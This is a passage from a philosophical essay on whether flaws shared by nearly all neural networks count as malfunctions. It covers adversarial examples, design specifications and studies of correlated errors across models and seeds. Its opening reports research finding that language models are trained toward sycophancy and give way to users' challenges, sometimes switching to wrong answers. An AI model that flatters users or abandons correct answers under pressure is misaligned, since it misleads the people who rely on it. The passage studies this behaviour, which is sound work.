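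These arguments show that training can select for truth, but they don't show that it selects only for truth. Dropping small balls of another colour into the sieve shows that it doesn't select for colour, because they pass too. A similar test of whether training selects for agreement is to compare answers that are equally accurate but differ in how far they agree with the user.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) did roughly this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They had a language model label pairs of answers from a preference dataset for 23 features, including truthfulness, and estimated how each feature affected people's preferences with the others held constant. Matching the user's beliefs was among the best predictors of preference, and truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The labels were imperfect and the data came from one developer,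 but on this evidence agreement was itself favoured and did not merely accompany other favoured features.

The reply is more plausible for some kinds of agreement. In *SycEval*, Fanous and colleagues (2025) challenged three models' answers in mathematics and medicine, and the models gave way in 58% of cases. They changed to a correct answer in about 44% of all cases and to a wrong one in about 15%. The challenges included corrections of wrong answers, so these proportions may not hold for ordinary users. Still, they show how training could select for accepting corrections and, as a by-product, lead models to give way sometimes when they shouldn't.

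The corresponding test for guessing keeps the model's knowledge the same and changes only whether it answers. Under right-or-wrong grading, answering raises the expected score from 0 to *p*, so this grading favours guessing itself. The defender can reply that guessing is favoured only because some guesses are accurate. That is true, but it doesn't stop guessing from being a function, just as supplying the brain with oxygen is a function of the heart even though the heart does so only by pumping.

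Fagerberg follows Neander in holding that a part malfunctions only when it can't produce its most proximal effect, the one it can produce more or less on its own. A clot may stop the blood from circulating while the heart still pumps well, so the heart's function is to pump. By the same reasoning, if a mechanism in the network wins approval *by* agreeing, or points *by* guessing, then its function is to agree or guess, and the approval and points are further effects.

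*Evolution, dysfunction and disease* makes an argument elsewhere that also counts against the reply. Hausman suggested that some of the liver's essential activities might be side effects of others that selection favoured. The paper answers that if a trait raises fitness in several ways, each adds to the selection on it, so all of them are functions. By this reasoning, if agreement and accuracy both raise the reward, both are functions. A model that endorses a user's mistake would perform one and fail at the other. The critic can then say that something has malfunctioned, but only by accepting the kind of conflict for which others criticise Garson.

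### Parts that cannot do what selection favoured

The philosopher Paul Sheldon Davies thinks the account can't make sense of malfunction at all. He argues that selection favoured hearts with the capacity to pump, not hearts in general. If "heart" names the type that selection favoured, then something that can't pump isn't a heart in that sense, and has no function to fail at. If the type is wider and includes the variants that selection eliminated, those variants have the function too. For instance, even pale wings in a wood blackened by soot would have the function of hiding moths against dark bark.

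The objection is easy to answer for a heart that pumped for sixty years and then failed, because it belonged to the favoured type and nothing in the account excludes it once it stops working. Hearts that were defective from birth are harder. One reply is to base membership in the type on descent and development instead of on what a part can do. In Holt-Oram syndrome, a mutation in a single gene can leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The organ is still a heart, though a defective one, because it descends from hearts that selection favoured for pumping and develops in nearly the same way. A shapeless lump of tissue would not be a defective heart. The boundary between the two is vague, but this reply allows a part to belong to the type without being able to do what the type was selected for.

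This reply works well within one training run. Each parameter keeps its place from one checkpoint to the next, so a component can be identified by its position, whereas between seeds its counterpart has to be found by its behaviour. Suppose a developer compresses a finished network by rounding its parameters, and the rounding ruins a head that used to copy names. Training favoured the head for copying names and never favoured losing that ability, so the head is malfunctioning. If the developer deleted the original and every user ran the compressed version, the head would be malfunctioning in every copy, which is the verdict the critic of Boorse wanted.

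The selected-effect account treats a head that never formed differently. If no run ever produced a component that could keep track of instructions through a long document, training had nothing to favour, and there is no working ancestor from which a defective one could descend. The inability might be the networks' most serious flaw, and their makers might have been trying to remove it for years, but on this account no part of the networks would be malfunctioning.

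## The design view, which judges a network by what it was built to do

On the design account, a network that loses track of its instructions is faulty because it fails to do what its makers wanted, even if no part of it is damaged. Organisms have no makers in this sense, so engineers may have a standard that physiologists lack.

A device can be normal on the design account and abnormal on a statistical one, or the reverse. Schwartz says that his cheap laser printer is in perfect working order, despite its relatively poor speed and resolution, because it works as its makers planned. A printer that is slower than 90% of printers may therefore be normal. A printer may also be faulty even though it is as fast as every other unit of its model, if they all print three pages a minute and the maker promised eight. Neither case is puzzling, because the standard comes from what the maker promised and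 buyers expect, not from the printers' actual speeds.

### A faulty copy and a faulty design

Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015), in *On malfunctioning software*, distinguish faults in an individual artefact from faults in its type. An individual artefact "dysfunctions" if it is less reliable or effective than we can justifiably expect for its type. A starter motor with a few missing teeth dysfunctions because it fails more often than normal motors of its type. But if every pen of some model writes badly, each pen writes as well as we can expect of that model. Floridi and colleagues would blame the design instead of calling the pens dysfunctional, though they would also hesitate to say the pens function properly.

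Floridi and colleagues used the term "misfunction" for harmful side effects. A camera that overheats may still take good pictures. If every camera of that model overheats, the model misfunctions, and the maker has to recall it. A harmful side effect counts as a misfunction if it is avoidable, however many products cause it. An oven that scorches the kitchen floor misfunctions because ovens can work without doing so. Cars that burn petrol can't avoid polluting, so they did not count pollution as a misfunction, though they expected this to change as cleaner cars became available at similar cost.

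What counts as a copy of a network depends on what we take its design to be. If the design is the finished list of parameters, each downloaded file is a copy, and a corrupted file is a faulty one. If the design is the training recipe, each seed produces a copy, and a run whose training error spiked produces a faulty one, like the motor with missing teeth. On either view, a flaw that appears with every seed is a design fault.

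Floridi and colleagues argue that all failures of ordinary software are design errors unless the hardware caused them. If a programmer means to multiply two numbers but writes a program that adds them, every copy adds correctly. De Haas and Houkes (2025), in *Can't Software Malfunction?*, reply that this argument wrongly treats software as self-contained and as fixing the behaviour of the machines that run it. In their view, performance can vary without hardware failures or design errors. A similar point applies to networks, because developers choose the training recipe but not the individual parameters. One bad run among twenty from the same recipe is a design error only if the recipe should have prevented it.

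If only individual copies can malfunction, Boorse is right that a near-universal flaw is not a malfunction. But it is still a fault under the design account, though not under Boorse's theory. An engineer can replace a faulty copy by training again with another seed, but a faulty design will produce the flaw again until someone changes the data, the training objective or the architecture. Engineers could still distinguish faulty copies from faulty designs if they called both malfunctions, so the choice of word seems to affect little beyond whether Boorse is right.

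### Images that fool networks but not people

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, describes a famous case in which researchers changed a picture of a panda in a way people could not see, and a network labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Attackers often find such changes by reversing the usual training method. They keep the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels in the direction that increases the error, within a limit on how much each pixel may change.

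Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tested an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. It labelled 94.1% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.7% when an attack could change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Adversarial examples exist for essentially all neural networks, according to Gorton and Lewis (2025) in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, so this vulnerability, if it is a flaw, is nearly universal.

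The usual defence is adversarial training, which includes altered images in the training data. This helps a great deal but does not solve the problem. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey *VanillaBench* (2026) correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of attacked ones.

### A defect or a correct use of the data

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the vulnerable networks are using real information. Suppose a classifier has to separate two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. A feature *f* assigns a number to each image *x*, and it is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

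E[*y* *f*(*x*)] > 0

It is robust if this remains true when an attacker adds the worst permitted change δ to each image:

E[min over δ of *y* *f*(*x* + δ)] > 0

Some features pass the first test but fail the second. Ilyas and colleagues called these features useful but non-robust, and claimed that ordinary classifiers rely on them heavily.

The main experiment in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" changed each training image slightly so that an existing network assigned it to a different class, then gave the image that wrong label. To a person, every image looked mislabelled. In the harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label. If cats became "dogs" and dogs became "frogs", a new network trained on these images that relied on visible features would call an ordinary dog a frog. Yet the new network labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images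 correctly, when guessing would give 10%. The tiny changes must therefore have contained patterns that help to identify real dogs.

Ilyas and colleagues concluded that adversarial examples are a fundamentally "human" phenomenon. Ears and tails are no more natural for a classifier to use than any other pattern that predicts the label equally well. On this view, the network does what it was trained to do, and people object because they cannot see the patterns it uses.

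Crawford and colleagues found that most strong attacks on one network also affect others trained the same way, but some weak attacks do not. They trained four more networks with the same method and different seeds, then checked whether images that fooled the first network also changed the others' answers. If the other networks' answers stayed the same, the attack had found a "bug", a blind spot in one network. When each colour value could change by up to 3, about 40% of successful attacks were bugs on their loosest criterion. At the more usual limit of 8, only 0.2% were. A network with a bug resembles a faulty copy, since the other networks resist the same attack. Most of the stronger attacks affect the whole group, so comparing the five networks would not single out the first as faulty.

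Agreement among the five networks does not by itself prove that the patterns are informative, since networks with the same architecture could share a quirk. But Crawford and colleagues also repeated the mislabelling experiment. With randomly chosen wrong labels, new networks reached 62.0% accuracy on ordinary images, but accuracy fell to 11.3%, barely better than guessing, when the researchers designed the changes not to fool the other networks.

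It is harder to settle whether these patterns are genuine features of dogs and cats. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) proposes that if the patterns are as useful as ordinary features, a network should be able to learn good general representations of images from them alone. Buckner suggests that some may be artefacts of processing, like lens flares. A flare is not part of the photographed scene, but it can help someone guess where the sun was.

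Gorton and Lewis think the main cause of adversarial vulnerability may be superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere slightly with one another. If 50 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1 and an attacker raises each by 0.1, each adds only 0.01 to the target, but together they add 0.5. In small artificial networks, they found that more superposition generally made attacks more effective and that adversarial training reduced superposition. They could not vary superposition directly in a realistic image classifier, so the evidence there is weaker.

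The two explanations may be compatible. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) gave small networks 30 strong features and 70 weak ones to compress into 20 dimensions. Adversarial training made the networks drop exactly the 70 weak features, which left fewer features to share the dimensions. However, the strong features were 30 times the size of the weak ones, so the experiment's design partly produced this result.

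Other work makes it harder to describe the networks as simply using good evidence. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, began with random noise and adjusted it until a classifier was more than 90% confident that it showed, say, a cat. The images still looked like noise to people. They varied in about 3,060 of 3,072 dimensions, while photographs of one class varied in roughly 10 to 20. Even the most robust of 18 networks accepted far too wide a range of images as members of a class. The comparison with photographs leaves out drawings and distorted pictures that people would also recognise, so it probably exaggerates the gap. A defender could also say that training never required the networks to reject noise.

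The two sides could accept all these experimental results and still disagree about whether the vulnerability is a defect. Using patterns that people can't see helps a classifier if its job is to label photographs like those in its training set as accurately as possible. But if its job is to report what people would see in an image, relying on those patterns makes it fail when someone alters them.

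### Why people set the standard

Researchers called the vulnerability a flaw because people still saw a panda in the altered image. Comparing the network with others could not have shown this, since the others were vulnerable too.

The numerical limit on how much an attack may change an image is a convenient substitute for human perception, and researchers question it when the two disagree. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports that people could not correctly classify about 10% of attacked images, so it treats such images as invalid and removes them from the test. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes two attacked images that a lecture audience misclassified in the same way as the model. Standard benchmarks would count both as the model's errors, because they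 assume that a change within the limit never alters what people see.

Meeting the numerical limit also does not guarantee that a network classifies images as people do. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, made 1,008 images to which pairs of robust classifiers gave different labels, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each classifier's labels matched individual people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time. The classifiers' average had to be near 50%, because anyone who chose one classifier's label rejected the other's. A fairer test used 17 robust models that had not been used to make the images. Their labels matched people's choices 67% of the time, compared with 81% agreement between people.

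A design theorist can explain why human perception matters by pointing to what buyers expect. Buckner mentions stop signs with stickers that make a recognition system classify them as yield signs. Anyone buying such a system for a car would expect it to recognize a sign that every driver can read, even if the specification covered only accuracy on ordinary photographs.

This makes the vulnerability a fault in a sign reader, but perhaps not in a program that sorts holiday photographs. There, it is more like an undesirable side effect, which Floridi and colleagues would consider avoidable only if a comparably useful alternative were available "without extraordinary effort". Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or similar architecture. The robust ones were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet,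 a larger collection, under the corresponding attack limits. For many users this loss of accuracy may be too great, in which case the vulnerability would be an unavoidable side effect, like pollution from petrol cars in 2015.

### Written specifications

Developers of language models now publish documents that are closer to the printer's specification than a benchmark is. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the Model Spec OpenAI's formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic's constitution describes how its Claude models should act and why. If such a document forbids flattery, sycophancy is a fault in every model the document covers, even if training rewarded it.

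However, no specification covers every case. Floridi and colleagues imagine a word processor that restarts when a user types in English, then switches to a right-to-left language, then indents the text. The requirements did not cover this sequence. They say that once someone discovers the problem, the developer adds the case to the requirements and fixes the program. But then people recognise the fault before the requirement exists, so the written requirement cannot make it a fault.

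A defender of the design view can answer that everyone already expected a word processor not to restart unprompted. This answer works less well for language models, because people have few settled expectations about matters such as how confident a model should be about events after its training data ends. A document that gives reasons as well as rules can help with unforeseen cases, though two readers may apply the same reason differently.

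Specifications can also contain conflicting instructions. The 2025 version of the Model Spec ranks OpenAI's own rules above developers' instructions, and those above users' requests, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails*. This ranking determines which instruction a model should follow, but it does not show that users are wrong to want something else. If a shop tells its chatbot to recommend only the shop's own products, an answer that follows this instruction may be useless to a customer who wants the best product on the market.

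Floridi and colleagues trace malfunction to gaps between the function a designer intends and the purpose a user has in mind. They exclude accidental uses, so a telephone does not malfunction by being a poor doorstop. But developers sell language models for almost any task involving text, which makes it hard to dismiss a user's purpose as accidental.

Schwartz's printer example suggests that makers alone should not decide what counts as a malfunction. If a manual listed occasional fires among a printer's features, buyers would still think a burning printer was faulty. But buyers' expectations depend partly on what they are used to. If every printer had printed three pages a minute for twenty years, few people would expect eight. Prevalence can therefore affect the design account too, unless someone has written down a higher standard or can explain why buyers ought to expect one.

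### Parts that nobody designed

In most machines, engineers give each part a job. A water heater has seals to keep carbon monoxide from escaping, so a seal that leaks the gas is faulty. Developers of a neural network specify its task and architecture, but they don't give individual attention heads jobs. Training determines what each head does.

On the design view, a network can be faulty even if none of its parts is. Floridi and colleagues describe a gas range that scorched the floor because its makers had not fitted an adequate heat shield. No part of the range had failed, but the range was badly designed. Similarly, a network can be faulty because it never formed a component for keeping track of instructions.

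To identify a faulty part, a defender can say that components inherit their jobs from the specified task. If the makers want coherent text and a head helps by copying names from earlier in a document, copying names is its job. If damage stops the copying, the head malfunctions, even though no engineer planned it. This seems reasonable, but it requires knowing what the head contributed before the damage, or what similar heads contribute in other networks. The design account then depends partly on the history or statistics that its rivals use.

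A component's specified jobs can also conflict. A component that detects a pattern people cannot see may improve accuracy on ordinary photographs but reduce it on photographs altered to fool the network. If the specification requires both kinds of accuracy without setting their relative importance, it does not determine whether the component is working well.

Even a clear requirement for the whole network may not determine how well each part must work. Suppose a task has two stages, each right 98% of the time independently of the other, and the answer is correct only if both are right. The network is then correct about 96% of the time. If the specification requires 98%, the network falls short, and making either stage perfect would be enough to fix it. The specification therefore gives no reason to call one stage faulty rather than the other.

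## How widely models, seeds and checkpoints share their errors

The dispute over common malfunctions matters in practice only if the proportion of networks sharing a flaw exceeds the prevalence ceiling, the largest proportion that a statistical account can classify as malfunctioning. For a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean, that ceiling is 20%.

The share of models that get an individual test question wrong often exceeds the 20% ceiling. If a group of models has an average accuracy of 75% on a benchmark, then on average 25% of the models get a question wrong, so at least one question must be above the ceiling. The same is true of any benchmark with average accuracy below 80%.

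A wrong answer to one question is a small flaw, like decay on one surface of one tooth. If every model missed different questions, Boorse could reply that each particular error was rare. That reply fails if the models miss the same questions, so we need to know how much their errors overlap and why.

### Agreement beyond what accuracy predicts

Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are usually right. Error consistency is a measure that corrects for this. *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) used it to compare image classifiers with people on several sets of images, including 160 line drawings.

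Suppose model A answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly and model B answers 70. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of the questions and both wrong on 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%, so their results would match on 62%. Suppose that in fact both are right on 65 questions and both wrong on 15, so their results match on 80%. Error consistency is the excess over chance divided by the largest possible excess:

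κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.47

Independent errors would give a κ of 0, and a perfect match would give 1. A negative κ means the models tend to fail on different questions.

Two models can have a positive κ just because the same questions are hard for both, even if they reach their answers in different ways. Suppose that both models always get 50 of the 100 questions right, and that each has an independent 50% chance on each of the other 50. Each is then 75% accurate, and κ is 0.33. κ is also calculated for a pair of models, so it doesn't measure how common a flaw is in a population. Two bad models among a hundred could fail on exactly the same questions and have a κ of 1, but only 2% of the models would have the flaw.

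### The same wrong answer

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They used answers from 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard, and from 349 models to 12,032 questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform.

Questions on Helm have three wrong options, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same option a third of the time if they chose at random. They picked the same one 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, models that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Nearly every pair of models agreed more often than chance.

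Kim and colleagues then estimated what predicts agreement. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer added about 7 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture added about 8. On Helm, accuracy made a bigger difference. Their regression predicts about 60% agreement for two models of average accuracy from different developers, and about 74% if each model is one standard deviation more accurate than average. Better models therefore seem to make fewer but more similar errors. This may partly be a selection effect. Accurate models get the ordinary questions right, so a larger share of the questions they miss may have wrong answer keys or very tempting wrong options.

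These figures leave out every case in which one model of the pair is right, so they do not show how many models miss a given question. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) provide such counts in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* They gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions that legal experts had reviewed. All 15 models were right on 95 questions and all 15 were wrong on five. On another 22, only one to three models were right.

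With 15 models, a question exceeds the 20% ceiling when at least four models fail it. The models' scores imply 1,164 wrong answers, an average of about 5.5 for each of the 210 questions that at least one model missed. Even if the errors were spread to keep as many questions as possible at or below the ceiling, at least 56 of the 305 questions would exceed it.

Manrique and colleagues also report that the failing models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This is less striking than it looks, because they give no chance rate and it isn't clear whether they include questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. If the 87% is the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option, the chance rate would be well above a third. For example, five models choosing at random among three wrong options would, on average, put 56% of their choices on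 the most popular one.

A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 90.5%. The vote beat 11 of the 15 models, so Manrique and colleagues' conclusion that voting does not help is too strong. But if 15 models with an average accuracy of 75% made independent errors, a majority would be right about 98% of the time, much more often than the actual vote.

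### Estimates and forecasts

Multiple-choice questions can push models towards the same wrong answer by offering it to them, a problem that numerical estimates avoid. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 questions whose answers can only be estimated to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an estimate ten times too high has an error of +1.

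All 15 models tended to overestimate quantities below a million and underestimate quantities above a billion. The median model's signed error fell by about 0.37 orders of magnitude for each tenfold increase in the true value. If such a model is unbiased at around two million, it will typically estimate a true value of ten billion as about 400 million.

This is the clearest case here of a bias that every model in a group shares. Comparing the 15 models would show which has the strongest bias, but not that all of them have it. (Whether it is a flaw is less clear. Anyone who is unsure of a quantity does well to guess nearer the middle of the range, and people do so too.)

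After Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this shared bias, the models' errors on individual questions still had correlations of 0.60 to 0.69, so averaging many answers helped little. Teams of 30 copies of one model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and teams of different models never did significantly better than copies of the best model alone.

The main number from forecasting is misleading, though it seems to provide even stronger evidence of shared errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026), three models from around 2024 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) gave probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three work like a single oracle with some noise.

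However, each error is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the outcome is the same for every model. This alone creates a correlation. Imagine two forecasters who know nothing and whose forecasts are unrelated, each scattered around 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points. If half the questions resolve to yes, the correlation between their errors is

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04) ≈ 0.86

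where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes and 0.04 the variance of the forecasts. A correlation of 0.77 therefore doesn't show that the models reason alike. Spiro contrasts it with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, but the contrast only means something if those values come from the same kind of calculation.

Spiro's results on bias are more useful here. All three models overestimated the chance of a yes, by 12, 7 and 14 percentage points on average. The combined forecast of people on the prediction site Metaculus had about half the squared error of the best model, so better forecasts were possible. But the sample is only three models, all of them old.

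### Bad questions, tempting answers and shared data

Models can share apparent errors for several reasons, which do not all affect the objection in the same way. If the answer key is wrong, the models may not have made an error, and if a question is ambiguous, there may be no fact about which answer is right. But tempting wrong options, shared training data and shared ancestry only explain what caused a real error.

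Questions that every model misses are the most likely to be flawed. Manrique and colleagues looked at the five that all 15 models got wrong. One relied on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous and one depended on a contested doctrine. In the other two, the right answer was "both" or "none of the above", and models tend to choose a more concrete option instead. Only those two look like evidence of a weakness that all the models share. Another question, which one model got right, was also flawed, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

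Bad questions explain less of the agreement on questions that some models get right. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 29 of 529 questions because the models agreed closely with one another but were far from the answer key. Four of these had answers that could be checked independently, and the models were right on all four. Most of the others were badly posed. Removing all 29 reduced the typical size of the models' average error on a question by only about 5%, so wrong keys were not the main cause of that error. However, this method treats agreement among models as evidence against the key, and a flaw that all the models shared would produce the same pattern.

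Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answer. To correct for wrong options that many models choose, they used the other 36 models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a question match, then calculated how far each pair exceeded the rate this predicted. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, the average excess was about 0.17 for the pairs whose writing was most similar in structure and 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

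This suggests that particular pairs have only modest similarities of their own, but it doesn't show that models in general share few flaws. If all 38 models chose the same wrong option, the correction would count their agreement on it as expected, and so remove from the result exactly the kind of flaw the objection is about.

Other studies have a similar limitation. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) looked for groups of questions that the same models tend to miss, as they might if the questions all required some piece of knowledge those models lacked. Across 24 models, the largest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. The preference stayed with the letters when the options were reordered, and the pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. Ali found little else. But the method relies on differences between models,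 so a question that all 24 miss contributes nothing to the analysis.

Shared training data is probably an important cause, although the evidence is indirect. Spiro compared the models' average bias in five subject areas with that of human forecasters from before ChatGPT existed, and found a correlation of 0.87. The models could have picked up these biases from human writing, but five data points are too few to rely on. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that four models all missed six of 46 hard science questions, and lists shared pretraining biases, shared misconceptions and faulty questions as possible causes. Fortuna and Bertalanič say that their correlations do not identify the cause.

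### Models with a common ancestor

Developers often make a new model by training an existing one further, and the new model can inherit its ancestor's flaws. For example, Kim and colleagues report that on Helm, when Meta's Llama 3.2 90B, which can process images, and its text-only relative Llama 3.1 70B were both wrong, they gave the same answer 97% of the time. For Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, the figure was 99.87%, and both models were wrong on about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that these two models were related. Whether or not they are, a researcher who treats them as independent will count nearly all of these errors twice.

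Counting models rather than the bases they descend from can make a flaw too common for a statistical cut-off to flag. Suppose a leaderboard lists 100 models, of which 40 descend from one flawed base and the other 60 from 12 sound bases, five from each. When each model counts once, 40% have the flaw, and a cut-off two standard deviations below the mean flags none of them. When each base counts once, only one in 13, or about 8%, has the flaw. The flawed base is then about 3.5 standard deviations below the mean, so the same cut-off flags it.

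Models descended from one base are therefore not independent members of a reference class. Counting each of them still makes sense for estimating how many users will encounter the flaw, but it is less useful for finding out what is typical of a kind of network, because the 40 descendants provide little more evidence about that than their base does.

But ancestry doesn't explain most of the agreement between models. In Kim and colleagues' regression for the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models with different developers and different architectures gave the same wrong answer on about 40% of the questions they both got wrong, three times the rate for random choice. Fortuna and Bertalanič found almost the same correlation between models from one family (0.83) as between models from different families (0.82 to 0.83), before any correction for the common bias. In the Colombian study, Claude Opus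 4.5's answers were closer to Gemini 3.1 Pro's than to Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That comparison includes correct answers, so it may mainly reflect that the two strongest models were both usually right.

### What every seed learns

Networks trained from the same recipe with different seeds share their data, architecture and training objective, though they don't inherit parameters from one another. They are likely to share flaws that come from the recipe and differ in flaws that come from chance.

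*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) draws much the same distinction. In a structural failure, the training data rewards the wrong solution. The paper cites a network for diagnosing skin cancer that relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. Ink predicted cancer in those photographs, so any network that fitted the data well should have learned to use it. In an underspecified failure, several solutions fit the data equally well, and chance determines which one a network learns.

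They focused mainly on underspecified failures, which they found in every application they tested. For instance, they trained ten networks to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the seed in the last stage of training. Two of them were almost equally well calibrated on the four types of camera used in training, but differed markedly on a fifth. An engineer who compares seeds has a good chance of noticing a flaw like this, since some of the networks don't have it.

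The same paper contains evidence of flaws that all seeds share. D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet-50, 50 times with different seeds. Average accuracy was 75.9% on ordinary test images, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points, and 19.7% on heavily pixelated images, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. With 50 runs and that standard deviation, no run can have scored above about 37% on the pixelated images, so all 50 lost more than half their accuracy. D'Amour and colleagues emphasise the much larger spread on the pixelated images. A cut-off two standard deviations below the mean would flag a run that scored 14% on those images and pass one that scored 20%.

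The runs also made many of the same mistakes. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings, average accuracy was 25.9%, and two runs gave the same label to 49.1% of the images on average. Two runs can both be right on at most 25.9% of the images on average, so they gave the same wrong label to at least 23%. With 113 classes in the test, chance would produce far less agreement.

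Some shortcuts fall between the two types. D'Amour and colleagues trained the language model BERT from five seeds and fine-tuned each result 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. They then tested whether the networks treated "a doctor is walking" as closer to "a man is walking" or to "a woman is walking", and did the same for other occupations. In all 100 networks, these judgements correlated with the real proportion of women in each occupation, with correlations ranging from 0.3 to 0.7. Every seed led to the shortcut, but the seed affected how strongly a network relied on it. Comparing the networks would pick out those that relied on it most, while the others would look normal.

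In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal and colleagues compared the answers of each language model run with those of another run of the same size. Their κ, which measures agreement on the chosen answer and not just on whether it was right, was about 0.5 at the end of training. So runs with nearly the same accuracy still differed on many individual questions. On four harder benchmarks, models of every size did no better than guessing, so networks of this kind lack the abilities these tests require, whatever the seed.

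The two runs in which training went wrong show how close a real population can come to the ceiling. Both were among the ten runs of the largest size, so they made up exactly 20% of that group. They therefore can't both have been more than two standard deviations below the mean on the same task, and the rule must have caught them on different tasks. If a third run had been equally bad, the rule would have missed all three.

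None of these networks is large by current standards, and larger models may differ less from seed to seed, or in other ways.

### Flaws that appear during training

Checkpoints from a single run are even less independent than models with a common base, because each is trained from the one before. A flaw in one checkpoint tends to persist in later ones, though further training can remove it.

Van der Wal and colleagues found that their models suddenly developed a strong preference for male words over female ones between training steps 100 and 1,000, as the models began to learn grammatical gender. Between steps 10,000 and 100,000, accuracy fell in all but the largest models. Van der Wal and colleagues attribute this drop to a known problem in small models, whose internal representations have too few dimensions for the vocabulary they must predict. Comparing a late checkpoint with an earlier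 one would reveal either change.

Another shared flaw seems to be temporary. Agreement between seeds peaked at a κ of about 0.7 around step 1,000, higher than at the end of training. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that all the runs start out choosing the same wrong answers. If so, those answers are, on Boorse's view, normal for a network of that age. By contrast, earlier checkpoints would not reveal the failure on the four harder benchmarks, because a network that ends training at chance level has probably never done better.

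How common a flaw is among checkpoints depends on when the developers saved them. In *PolyPythias*, 143 of each run's 154 checkpoints come from step 1,000 or later, so a flaw present from then on is in 93% of them. To save computing time, van der Wal and colleagues tested only 27 checkpoints per run, spaced more closely at the start. The same flaw would be in 59% of these. Both figures are far above the ceiling, but the figure for a flaw that appeared late in training could be above it on one schedule and below it on the other. Reporting when a flaw appeared is therefore more informative than reporting the share of checkpoints that have it.

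### Which flaws exceed the ceiling

Among seeds, flaws caused by the training recipe are clearly more common than the ceiling allows. All 50 image classifiers failed on pixelated images, and all 100 sentence-comparison networks picked up the occupational stereotype. Flaws caused by an accident in one run usually stay below the ceiling, so comparing seeds is a good way to find them. Among checkpoints, any flaw that appears early and persists will exceed the ceiling almost automatically.

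The evidence is less complete for models from different developers. All 15 models tested showed the bias in numerical estimates, and many questions about Colombian law were each answered incorrectly by more than a fifth of the models tested on them. But some of those questions were faulty, and the studies that correct most carefully for tempting answer options or overall skill can't detect a flaw that every model has.

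A study that could settle the matter would test models built on many separately trained base models, with several seeds for each. It would use open-ended rather than multiple-choice questions, and experts would check the answer key without seeing the models' answers. For each question, it would report the share of base models that failed, not an average over pairs of models.

The hardest part would be finding enough bases. If 30% of all possible bases had a flaw, a sample of ten would contain two or fewer flawed ones about 38% of the time, so the study would wrongly place the flaw at or below the ceiling. A larger sample would help, but few organisations train large language models from scratch, and those that do probably use much of the same web text.

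## Whether a trait found in nearly every network is a flaw

Suppose such a study found a trait in nearly every base model. A defender of the statistical account would say that this is probably how such networks work. A critic would reply that a common trait can still be a flaw, since nearly every image classifier is vulnerable to adversarial examples. Researchers have faced this question with two traits of transformers, the type of network behind most language models and many image models. In both cases, they made progress by building networks without the trait and measuring how well they worked.

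### Artefact tokens in vision transformers

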